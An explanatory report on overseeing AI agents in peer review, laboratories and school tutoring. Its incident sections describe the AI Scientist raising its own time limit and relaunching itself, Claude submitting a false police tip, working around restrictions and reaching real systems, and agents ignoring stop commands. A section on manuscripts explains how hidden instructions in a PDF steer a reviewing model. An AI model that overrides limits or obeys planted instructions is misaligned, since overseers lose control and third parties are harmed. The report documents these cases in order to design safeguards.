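| Correct claims accepted | 810 | 912 |

Agent B makes half as many mistakes, but its reviewers have become less critical, so 20 errors still get through. The laboratory does keep 102 more correct claims, which makes B the better agent if a wrong claim wastes an afternoon. Despite its higher accuracy score, B is no safer when a wrong claim could send a drug into a trial.

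The same arithmetic gives a minimum catch rate for a new agent. If 2% of the old agent's claims were wrong and accepted, and the new agent errs at rate *e*, reviewers have to catch at least 1 − 0.02/*e* of its errors to do no worse. That minimum is 60% at 95% accuracy and zero at 98%, where the new agent does no worse even if reviewers catch nothing. But the number of accepted errors can still rise if the number of claims does. If Agent B is so cheap that the laboratory asks it for 5,000 claims, 100 errors get through even at the same catch rate.

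The test takes a long time because telling apart catch rates of 80% and 60% requires about 80 planted errors per measurement, and more if a few reviewers see most of them. With one planted error in every 20 claims, reviewers would have to check 1,600 claims for each measurement. Planting errors more often would be faster, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes look harder, so the result would overstate how well they normally do.

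When the catch rate is too low, telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help for long. Mo suggests dividing review into three tiers: automated checks on everything, human review of a random sample and of anything the checks flag, and full review of high-stakes claims. Reviewers then have fewer claims to read and more reason to read each one properly.

### What journals, conferences and funders allow

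Journals broadly agree that an AI system can't be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations most medical journals follow, says this is because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. It also wants authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper.

The rules for reviewers vary more. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) collected the policies of 111 leading conferences and journals in May 2026.

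| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Conferences that partly allow AI mostly permit help with language. Fifteen of the 18 medical journals in that row forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript, because it is confidential.

Rules limiting reviewers' use of AI models were hard to enforce at ICML 2026. One policy banned models completely, while a permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Common reasons were workload and uncertainty about which uses were allowed. The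 true rates could be higher because the organisers had excluded reviewers they caught breaking the ban, and others who broke the rules may not have answered.

The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that the organisers had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the permissive policy. Because so many reviewers ignored the rules, this comparison measures the effect of the rules rather than of AI itself. It still suggests that a ban alone is unlikely to change which papers a venue accepts.

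In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health began capping each lead researcher at six grant applications a year and refusing those that AI had substantially developed. The cap is easy to enforce, but the AI rule depends on detecting AI text, which is unreliable. Google DeepMind reports that the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Interviews test whether applicants understand their own proposals, but they cost more and may favour experienced speakers.

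### The AAAI-26 pilot

In a trial for its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code and search the literature, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

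Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses, rating individual reviews on scales from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest gaps in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points nobody had considered (0.61). They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and contain technical errors. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from the AI, so the ratings measure opinion better than accuracy.

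Biswas and colleagues also had a model insert 783 flaws into published papers, one at a time. The review system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It caught 76% of errors affecting correctness but only 45% of those affecting significance, which matches the written complaints. A venue also needs to know how often the system flags sound work as flawed, and the survey suggests that this happens.

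Leaving out the scores was sensible. When Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 conference submissions, human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two open models gave 7.9. The open models scored rejected papers about as highly as accepted ones. Model scores may be especially inflated for agent-written papers, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

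A single labelled AI review also has an advantage over secret AI use. *Fighting Fire with Fire* points out that when several reviewers privately consult similar models, their mistakes become correlated. An editor may then mistake one opinion for three independent ones. Only 13.8% of the AAAI reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so most believed they were still making up their own minds.

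### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

A PDF can contain text that readers don't see, such as white letters on a white page. Software that extracts the PDF's text will pass these hidden words to a language model along with the rest. The model receives the reviewer's request and the manuscript together, and can't reliably distinguish instructions from material to assess. An author could therefore hide a request for a favourable review in the manuscript, and a reviewer who uploaded the file would see the resulting praise but not the request.

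To catch rule-breakers, ICML hid instructions in every paper whose reviewers were barred from using language models. The instructions told any model that read the paper to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from about 170,000. Staff then searched the reviews for those phrases and checked each match by hand. They identified 398 offenders who were also authors, and rejected 497 of their submissions. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match across roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000.

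The trap flagged only about 1.5% of reviews, far below the share of reviewers who admitted using a model. Many of those reviewers had probably used it only to polish their own text, and others could have deleted the odd phrases. Still, hundreds of reviews contained the phrases, so models in everyday use followed hidden instructions. Making a model insert a phrase is easier than changing its verdict, but a venue should assume that some authors will try to change the verdict.

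AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says the organisers tested their system against such manipulation before using it. A venue can also compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page and reject papers where they differ. Neither method catches everything, which is another reason to leave the decision to people who have read the paper. A laboratory that has an agent summarise outside papers faces the same risk.

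### Registers and checklists

Bisht and colleagues propose a central register for all AI-generated hypotheses. Researchers in several fields already preregister studies by recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. For agents, a register would expose unreported attempts by showing how many hypotheses failed for each one that succeeded. It could also preserve failures that journals don't publish. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists did.

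Registering every hypothesis is impractical, though. Tang and Yang's study alone would have added 219,655 entries, very few of which anyone will test. A better rule would require registration when an agent begins a test whose result someone may publish. Even then, an agent could run a quick analysis first and register only the hypothesis that worked, so someone would need to check the register against the agent's time-stamped log. Competitors also shouldn't be able to read entries until the work is finished. With those conditions, preregistration is worth requiring for drug studies and other work where a false positive would have serious consequences, but it would add little to an early search for ideas.

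Reporting checklists are easier to introduce. Each item in Ding and colleagues' checklist names the failure it guards against and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. Google DeepMind mentions "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind a paper's main insights. But an agent can fill in a form as fluently as it writes a paper. In Ding and colleagues' own work, two people coding the same research systems agreed more often about which files a team had released than about how the system checked novelty or selected its results. An item requiring a link to the complete log is therefore more useful than an item about whether the team selected results fairly. As of Mo's 2026 paper, no major journal required authors to submit such logs.

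### Who answers for an error

Suppose an agent analyses a drug trial, mixes up two units and writes a paper that overstates the drug's benefit. Nobody on the team did the analysis themselves. Mo observes that people accept a colleague's explanation partly because the colleague has a reputation to lose, can face sanctions, and can answer follow-up questions. An agent has no career to lose, and its account of its reasoning may not match what it did. Mo therefore wants each paper to name the person responsible for verifying each of the AI's contributions.

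Making a named person responsible for agent-written research is a sound principle, but signing can easily become a formality. In the ICML survey, 83% of the reviewers who had used a model said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews, although one admitted to not feeling like the full owner of the review. A junior researcher who signs for 400 claims in one afternoon takes the blame for errors they had no real chance to prevent. Only blaming that researcher would be unfair and would do nothing to improve the next paper.

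Each party should be held responsible for what was in its power to do. The authors are responsible to the journal for the published claim, whoever or whatever produced it, and have to correct it if it is wrong. The named verifier is responsible for the checks they agreed to make. The head of the laboratory is responsible for giving the verifier enough time, access to the logs and a task within their expertise. The supplier should also be held responsible if it changed the model without notice or hid a known defect. A laboratory can enforce this more easily if the contract requires notice of changes.

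Each person who signs should therefore add a short note on what they checked, how, and for how long. In the drug example, a statistician might write that they recalculated the main result from the raw data and confirmed the units. If nobody on the team can do that, the laboratory should find someone who can before submitting the paper.

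## Limiting what agents can do in laboratories and on computer systems

Checking an agent's result can confirm that it is correct, but not that the agent obtained it safely. For example, an agent might measure a melting point accurately but leave the furnace on all weekend, or find the right figure for a report by bypassing a website's payment page.

An agent that can act can cause three kinds of harm. The first is physical accidents, such as fires, spills and broken equipment. The second is misuse, where someone uses the agent for dangerous biology or chemistry, or a well-meaning project drifts into it. The third is action outside the assigned task, such as sending a form that nobody asked the agent to send. An approver has to consider each kind separately, because a safeguard against one may not prevent another. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request can still knock over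 a bottle.

### How well models recognise hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can spot dangers in laboratory work. The version published in January 2026 covers 19 models, none of which scored above 70% on identifying hazards. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably do better. But even a much higher score wouldn't be enough. In a weekend run with 20 separate hazards, an agent with a 98% chance of recognising each one has about a 33% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰).

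*Safe-SDL* (2026) uses such results to argue that self-driving laboratories need safety limits in the system around the model, and that each scientific field needs its own limits. A robot also has to detect a hazard before it can avoid it. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for recognising laboratory hazards and planning around them, points out that many hazards, such as transparent glassware, are hard to see, and that the damage is usually irreversible.

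For misuse, the main question is whether a model refuses harmful requests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models and found that nearly all did well on basic content safety but carried much higher risks in scientific work and autonomous action. When a request looked like an academic question, several models gave out specialised knowledge they should have withheld. The reliability of a supplier's claim that its model refuses dangerous requests therefore depends on how hard the test requests were. According to *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), earlier tests mostly used requests that took little scientific knowledge to understand, or questions that carried little risk. *SoSBench* tests scientifically sophisticated misuse in six fields.

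A laboratory shouldn't rely on an agent's refusals alone. It can also use controls that don't depend on how someone words a request, such as limiting who uses the agent, keeping control of purchasing, and sending the agent's projects to the same safety committee that reviews hazardous work by people.

### Six safeguards at the bench

The simplest safeguard is a list of the materials, quantities and equipment that the agent may use. The laboratory should enforce it physically where possible, for example by loading only the listed materials into a robot. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the list or order supplies.

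Software should then check each plan against the real state of the bench, as VERID does with its digital copy. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents are particularly good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without achieving the real goal. It recommends using simulations as filters, not as replacements for real experiments. Laboratories also need to compare the digital copy with the bench regularly. A barcode scan can confirm that the right bottle is in place, and a balance can confirm roughly how much it holds, though neither would reveal that someone had filled it with the wrong liquid.

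A hardware interlock is a physical or electrical device that blocks a dangerous action, such as a switch that stops a centrifuge from spinning while its lid is open. It works regardless of what the agent decides, even if the software has crashed. But it covers only dangers that an engineer foresaw, and people sometimes disable interlocks that slow them down. To check that an interlock works, an assessor should watch a technician try the forbidden action on an empty machine.

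Some steps are dangerous but necessary, such as heating a flammable liquid. A person should approve each of these after seeing the exact material, amount and temperature, along with the steps before and after. If nobody answers, the robot should wait in a state that is safe for hours, which rules out stopping with a hot flask halfway between two stations.

The emergency stop has to work independently of the model. Tong and colleagues found that models carrying out tasks as agents tended to fixate on the goal and disregard commands from humans trying to intervene, so sending the agent a message to stop is not enough. A button should cut power to the motors and heaters directly but leave ventilation and cooling running, because shutting those off may cause an accident. At night the stop has to trigger automatically. The A-Lab correctly halts before it alerts a student, since a sleeping student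 may not see the alert for an hour.

Finally, the laboratory needs a complete log of commands, sensor readings, approvals and refusals, stored where the agent can't change it. The refusals are especially useful because they show faults in the agent's plans even when nobody has been hurt, for example if an interlock blocked the same action 30 times last month.

### When safe steps make an unsafe sequence

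Suppose a laboratory allows a robot to add at most 60 ml of liquid in one step. An agent adds 60 ml of water to a 100 ml beaker, then adds another 60 ml to rinse the pipette. A check applied to each step separately will approve both, even though together they spill 20 ml of water across the bench.

Software can easily prevent this spill by keeping a running total. Sequences of steps are harder to judge when the danger lies in their purpose. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard for such cases that extends an earlier system, SafeScientist, which filters each stage of a research project separately. If SafeScientist's first stage flags a topic as risky, the stage that runs the experiments doesn't receive the warning.

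SciTrace keeps a running record of a project's risk from the first idea to the final review, using five levels from "safe" to "block". Before every tool call, a language model checks whether the request is harmful, whether this call and all the earlier ones form a dangerous sequence, and whether the call is safe by itself. SciTrace then allows, changes or blocks the call. If it intervenes, it suggests a safer way to continue. In one biology task, SafeScientist approved each of three calls separately, but SciTrace blocked the third and redirected the agent to a harmless organism.

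The test tasks came from six scientific fields. In 80 of them, SafeScientist approved every tool call, but OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of these, or 79%. It did worst in information science, where the danger was more often a data leak than a harmful substance, catching nine out of 14. With the same underlying model, the share of tool calls rated safe rose from 78.1% under SafeScientist to 92.5% under SciTrace. The sequence check alone raised it to 89.7%, so most of the gain came from looking at earlier calls.

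These results support checking whole sequences, but the 79% is uncertain because it relies on a model's judgment of which sequences were unsafe. In an informal comparison on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in physics and materials science. SciTrace also uses the same model for the research and the safety check, so both may miss the same hazards. Since all 80 sequences counted as unsafe, the 79% doesn't measure how often SciTrace would interrupt harmless work.

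SciTrace made each run 37% to 44% slower, which hardly matters for an overnight literature review but could matter for a robot partway through a timed reaction. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well SciTrace would work in automated laboratories. An approver can reasonably accept such a system as an additional filter, but not as a replacement for an interlock, because 17 of the 80 unsafe sequences still got through.

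### Safeguards before autonomy, and the cost of approvals

Tang, Jin and colleagues, whom Swaminathan and colleagues cite, state their position in the title of *Prioritizing Safeguarding over Autonomy* (2025). The case for putting safeguards first is strongest in laboratories, because some mistakes there, such as releasing toxic gas, can't be undone. Nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences in advance, so a laboratory that grants autonomy first will discover some of the missing safeguards through accidents.

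Holding back every agent until its safeguards are perfect also has a drawback, because the laboratory gives up the agents' speed indefinitely. According to Sisson, the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Some faults also appear only in use, such as the film of dye that VERID's simulator missed. The sensible compromise is to start with harmless materials, as Delley and colleagues did with food dye and water, and then allow the agent one new type of step at a time.

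Requiring approval for every action may not make an agent safer. At the A-Lab's speed nobody could keep up, and reviewers could start approving actions without properly checking them, as the tutors reviewing LearnLM's drafts might have done. There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens in laboratories, but an invented example illustrates the risk.

Suppose an agent's weekend run has 400 steps, four of them dangerous. A biologist who spends a minute approving each step needs almost seven hours and is paying little attention by the end. If the biologist catches half of the dangerous steps, two go ahead. Suppose instead that software selects 20 steps for approval, including 80% of the dangerous ones, and the biologist catches 90% of those because there are so few steps to read. Together they catch 72% of the dangerous steps (0.8 × 0.9), so on average about one goes ahead instead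 of two.

Selective approval is safer than having a person approve every step when *s* × *d*₁ is greater than *d*₂. Here *s* is the share of dangerous steps that the software selects for approval, *d*₁ is the share of those selected steps that the person catches, and *d*₂ is the share of all dangerous steps that the person would catch when approving every step. In the example, *d*₁ is 0.9 and *d*₂ is 0.5, so the software has to select at least 56% of the dangerous steps. A laboratory can measure all three shares by planting dangerous steps in plans that run only on a simulator.

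Steps that the software fails to flag are still a problem, because nobody reviews them. A laboratory should therefore have a fixed rule that sends certain steps, such as any use of a listed chemical, to a person, and let the software decide only which of the other steps to send.

### How The AI Scientist changed its time limit

The AI Scientist worked entirely on a computer, where the hazards differ from those in a laboratory. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to allow more time instead of making the experiments faster, according to the original paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour written partly by the system's developers, reports that it raised a two-hour limit to four.

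An experiment had run out of time, the limit was in code that the system could edit, and raising it was the quickest fix, so a wish to escape control isn't needed to explain the change. In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running programs grew until a person stepped in. In a third, it saved a copy of its model at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage.

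None of this did much harm, and the system's developers reported it openly. They had done very little to isolate the system from the computer it ran on, and they recommended running it in a sealed environment with limited storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers.

### Anthropic's report on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real computer systems. In some, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form. In others, it got around restrictions on data or limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the impact minimal.

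The best-known case began with a routine test in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model submitted a made-up sighting through the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

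Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In a separate case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Better instructions might have prevented the false tip, but they can't be the only safeguard if a model sometimes doesn't stop where it should.

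Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The same trait makes an agent useful when half the papers it needs are behind a paywall, so removing it completely in training might make an agent give up too easily. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) says in its headline that this will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Bot Mutiny quotes a narrower condition, that Anthropic must confirm its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Monitoring that meets this condition can still miss a new kind of behaviour.

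Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious. Few laboratories or schools could search on that scale, so they need limits that prevent such actions.

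### Limits for an agent on a computer

Each of these incidents points to a safeguard.

| What happened | What made it possible | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist changed its time limit | It could edit the code that set the limit | Keep limits outside the agent's environment |
| It relaunched itself and filled the storage | Too little isolation from the computer | Cap programs, storage and spending |
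| Claude sent a false tip | Live internet access, and instructions that didn't mention forms | No live internet by default; separate permission to submit anything |
| Claude reached real systems during a simulation | A configuration mistake that nobody had noticed | Test the isolation before the run |

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with most of these safeguards. The agent can rewrite parts of its own software, so its designers wanted containment that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Each run takes place in a fresh environment with no network access, read-only main files, and no passwords or scoring code. The surrounding software rejects any edit that changes a protected file, and people can undo every change the agent makes to itself. Any change that raises the agent's score by a suspiciously large amount must wait for review.

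The agent also has a spending limit. Once a run's cost reaches the limit, the run ends at the agent's next request to the model, so it can go slightly over. A laboratory with a strict budget should therefore set the limit below that budget. Buyers should also check which mode the agent runs in. Normally a person must approve any new scoring method the agent proposes, but in autonomous mode three automatic checks replace that approval.

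Giving an agent only the access its task needs requires listing what it may do and blocking everything else. A list of prohibited actions is weaker because someone has to think of every harmful action beforehand. Anthropic's list, for example, left out forms. A list of permitted actions will also have gaps, but a gap there usually stops useful work, and someone will report it the same day.

A literature agent is much less useful without internet access, so a laboratory can give it stored copies of papers or access to a few named databases, as "The AI Scientist" suggests. Before each important run, someone should try to reach a blocked website from inside the agent's environment. This takes a minute, and a similar check could have exposed the mistake behind the four cybersecurity incidents.

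Agents have to be shut down faster than a person can manage alone. If someone takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, an agent that acts every two seconds will have taken 300 actions by then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious. When the classifier flags an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A full shutdown should also end every program the agent started and cancel its passwords, or a copy of the agent may keep running. The laboratory should rehearse the shutdown and measure how long it takes.

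### A tutor that can read records or submit work

A tutoring agent with access to a school's systems needs the same limits. No published case like the Philadelphia one involves a tutoring agent, but one that fills in forms on a course website could make the same kind of mistake. For example, an agent told not to submit assignments could still submit a quiz by filling in the last answer, if the website then submits the quiz automatically.

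| Task | What the tutor may access | How the school enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next exercise | Current topic and recent mistakes in that subject | A separate tutor account that can't open medical, family or disciplinary notes |
| Help with an assignment | The task and the student's draft, to read only | The course website rejects edits and submissions from the tutor's account |
| Send messages | The student, and one named member of staff for urgent alerts | A fixed list of recipients |
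| Look something up | Pages that teachers have chosen and stored | No connection to the live internet |

The tutor's separate account matters most. If the tutor uses the student's login, the website's records won't show which of them submitted a piece of coursework. With its own account, the tutor can explain a question, but the student has to submit the work. Schools also have data-protection duties for these records, but blocking the tutor's access to a file prevents it from leaking that file regardless of the contract.

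Here too, steps that are safe separately can cause harm together. Suppose a tutor is allowed to read a student's marks and to post on the class forum. If it mentions the student's low marks in a helpful post, it has published a private record through two permitted actions. The fixed list of recipients prevents this because the forum isn't on it.

An assessor can test for persistence with a dummy student account. They ask the tutor to help finish a quiz that nobody can complete without submitting it, and check that the tutor stops and explains why. They should repeat the test many times and check the website's records as well as the chat, because the tutor may say it stopped when it didn't.

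The school also needs a way to turn the tutor off for every pupil at once, including in the evening, and a named person with the authority to do it. A pupil may have just told the tutor about something frightening when it is turned off, so the shutdown screen should say how to reach a person, and the urgent alerts should still go out.

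## Standards, certification and contracts for AI in schools

A school can itself block a tutoring agent from its records, but it can rarely inspect how the supplier built and tested the product or handles pupils' data, so it depends on government guidance, certificates, contract terms and laws. Before relying on any of these, whoever approves the agent needs to know who checks that the supplier complies and whether anyone tests what students learn.

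### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January 2026, sets out England's product safety standards. They are mainly for suppliers, though schools can use them to compare products. The standards are guidance, and a ministerial answer in *Primary Education*, on the website Parallel Parliament, says only that the department "continues to encourage" companies to comply. Some of what the standards describe, such as data protection, is already compulsory by law.

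A supplier should first state whom the product is for and what it does, without exaggeration. Most of the older standards fall into six areas:

- Filtering: the product blocks harmful content for the whole length of a conversation. This includes images, other languages, misspellings, and use on a pupil's own phone through a school account.
- Monitoring: it logs prompts and replies, and alerts staff when a pupil looks for harmful material or says something that suggests they are in danger.
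- Security: it resists "jailbreaking", which means talking a model out of its restrictions, and lets the school give different users different permissions.
- Privacy: it explains in age-appropriate language what data it collects. The supplier may not train models on pupils' work without permission.
- Testing: the supplier tries the product with a realistic range of users, and tests each new version before release.
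- Governance: the supplier assesses the risks, runs a complaints procedure and makes its safety policies available.

An assessor can check some of this in an afternoon. The supplier must confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for protecting pupils from harm, before switching the product on. The assessor can test this by logging in as a dummy pupil, typing a worrying message and checking whether the lead receives an alert. High-risk alerts must go out "within an agreed timescale", so the school should agree one that covers evenings and holidays.

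Other requirements are harder to assess because they have no pass mark. Filtering has to be effective and reliable, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether a filter that stops 98 of 100 harmful requests complies. The requirement for "sufficient" testing has the same problem. A school therefore has to set its own limits.

### Hints first, then a genuine attempt

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) described outcomes and left the methods to suppliers. Its January 2026 update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation, which are much more specific about how a tutor should behave.

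By default, an AI tutor should not give final answers or complete worked examples. If a pupil asks it to solve 2(x + 3) = 14, it should ask what they would do first, then perhaps hint that the 2 multiplies everything in the bracket, and then show one step. It should give the full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should be inconvenient or require a teacher's approval.

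An assessor can easily test whether a tutor gives hints first by asking for the answer in the opening message. Testing for a "genuine attempt" is much harder because the standards don't define the term. A pupil who types "x = 1" at random has entered an attempt, while one who writes "I don't get what the bracket means" hasn't, although the second is trying harder. Pupils can easily fool a tutor that accepts any number, but requiring a sensible first step may shut out those who are most stuck. The assessor should get the supplier's rule for what counts as an attempt in writing and test it with both kinds of message.

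Trials of giving hints first have had mixed results, but doing so is still a reasonable default for homework, where the temptation to copy is strongest. The standards allow exceptions, such as for reviewing prior knowledge. A supplier could argue that this covers an entire revision product, so a school buying one should ask whether the supplier is relying on the exception.

Products should also report to teachers how often pupils ask for cognitive offloading and how much of it the product provides. Signs of offloading include pupils clicking a button that reveals the solution, pasting text into an answer box, and accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of the answer.

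Software can log all of these actions, but they are an unreliable guide to who did the thinking. A pupil who pastes in a paragraph may have written it themselves in another program. If a pupil retypes ChatGPT's answer from a phone, the log will show only typing. A pupil with a disability who depends on automatic suggestions may appear to have cheated more than anyone else in the class.

The standards also give no formula for the offloading rate. Suppose a pupil sends 40 messages while working on ten problems, and six of them, spread over three problems, ask for the answer. One supplier could report offloading in 15% of messages and another in 30% of problems, and both would be right. Schools can't compare products' rates unless suppliers calculate them the same way. Even a reliable rate would be a poor substitute for an unaided test, because it describes how pupils behave with the tutor.

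Suppliers should also publish a "child-development impact plan" with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review intervals. This is as close as the standards come to requiring evidence of learning. An approver should ask for the plan and check whether its outcome measures include an unaided test, which the standards don't require.

### Human-like design, distress and flattery

Under the section on emotional development, suppliers should not give products a personality. A tutor should avoid names, avatars and phrases such as "I think", except in short, clearly marked role-play, such as practising a conversation in French. It should not tell a pupil "You can trust me" or invite them to talk about their feelings. It should also have time limits that pupils can't bypass. When a pupil reaches a hard limit, the session ends until a teacher or administrator resets it. There may be nobody available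 to do that when a pupil is working at home in the evening, so the school has to decide in advance what happens to unfinished homework.

The then education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, explained part of the reasoning in Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (2026), citing high-profile cases that had raised the risk of a link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm. Such cases are a good reason to direct distressed pupils to a person, but weak evidence that avoiding the word "I" makes an AI maths tutor safer. An assessor can count pronouns in minutes, but the time limits and the reports on long sessions probably matter more, because a tutor with no name and no pronouns could still keep a lonely child talking for hours.

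*Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) reports that many of the changes in the update also reflect what students said in a consultation. Students' worries deserve attention, but they aren't evidence of whether a particular design works. The department acknowledges that it may extend or change the lists on cognitive and emotional development as more research appears.

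On mental health, a product should look for signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help" and sudden increases in night-time use. It should then point the pupil to support or alert the safeguarding lead. The standards set no minimum for how many cases a product must catch and no maximum for false alarms. If five of 1,000 pupils are in serious distress in a given week, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others, the safeguarding lead gets about 24 alerts, of which only four are real. That may be acceptable, but only if someone has time to follow up all 24. False alarms will also rise before exams, when more pupils work at night.

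The manipulation section also covers tools for teachers. It rules out flattery, unjustified confidence, and pressure such as telling a pupil that their classmates have already finished. An assessor can test for flattery by submitting a bad essay several times and checking whether the tool praises it. Teachers should judge the responses, because flattery can be hard to distinguish from the encouragement a tutor should give.

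Even specialists are still working out what compliance looks like. In its *Call for Submissions*, AIEOU, a group at the University of Oxford, asks people to invent examples of products that meet the standards, products that fail them, and edge cases that are hard to interpret. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), whose executives had helped the department to develop the standards, published a table explaining how its product meets each one. The rules on hints and human-like design mostly don't apply to Teachmate's platform, because they concern products for pupils and the platform is for teachers. Davies suspects that many tools already in schools don't yet comply. An approver can use a supplier's table as a list of claims to test.

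### The certification scheme opened for consultation

An independent certificate would save each school from testing these claims itself. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, reports in *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* that the government rejected schools bill amendments that would have introduced clear standards for classroom technology, and promised only to "consider consulting" on a certification scheme for generative AI. By 8 October 2026 ministers had decided to go ahead with a scheme, but Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, found few details and no answer on whether companies would have to take part.

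On 10 November, the Department for Education opened a consultation covering England, titled "Introducing an EdTech and AI product safety certification scheme". The scheme for education technology (edtech) and AI products would include AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, filtering tools, and the management information systems that hold pupil records. Accredited assessors would check the products, and there would be fees. The scheme would take at least 18 months to set up. The consultation closes on 4 February 2027, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *DfE Launches Consultation into Certification Scheme for EdTech and AI Products* (2026).

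Press accounts differ on whether the scheme is compulsory. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that products "will have to meet safety standards", while Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, writes that participation may become a legal requirement if uptake is low. Lucas's account is more precise. The scheme would start as voluntary, so companies could continue selling to schools without meeting the standards unless they wanted the certificate.

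Lucas describes a scheme run inside the department, whereas the UK Safer Internet Centre welcomes independent certification. Both can be right, because the department would run the scheme and accredited assessors would examine the products. How independent the assessment is depends on details such as who chooses and pays the assessor for each product, since an assessor chosen and paid by the supplier has a reason to be lenient.

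The DfE certification scheme does not exist yet, so a supplier that describes its AI tutor as "DfE certified" is making a false claim, and one that says it is "ready for certification" is giving its own opinion.

Accreditation would focus on safety, so a certificate would not show that a tutor helps pupils learn. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports on a government-funded pilot which found that many firms made claims about their products' impact, most of which were "impossible to substantiate". The government is looking at learning separately. *Approaches to developing the education technology edtech impact testbed scoping report* considers how to set up a testbed for measuring impact, and warns that schools without timely evidence may buy tools that don't work as promised.

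### Cost, delay and paper compliance

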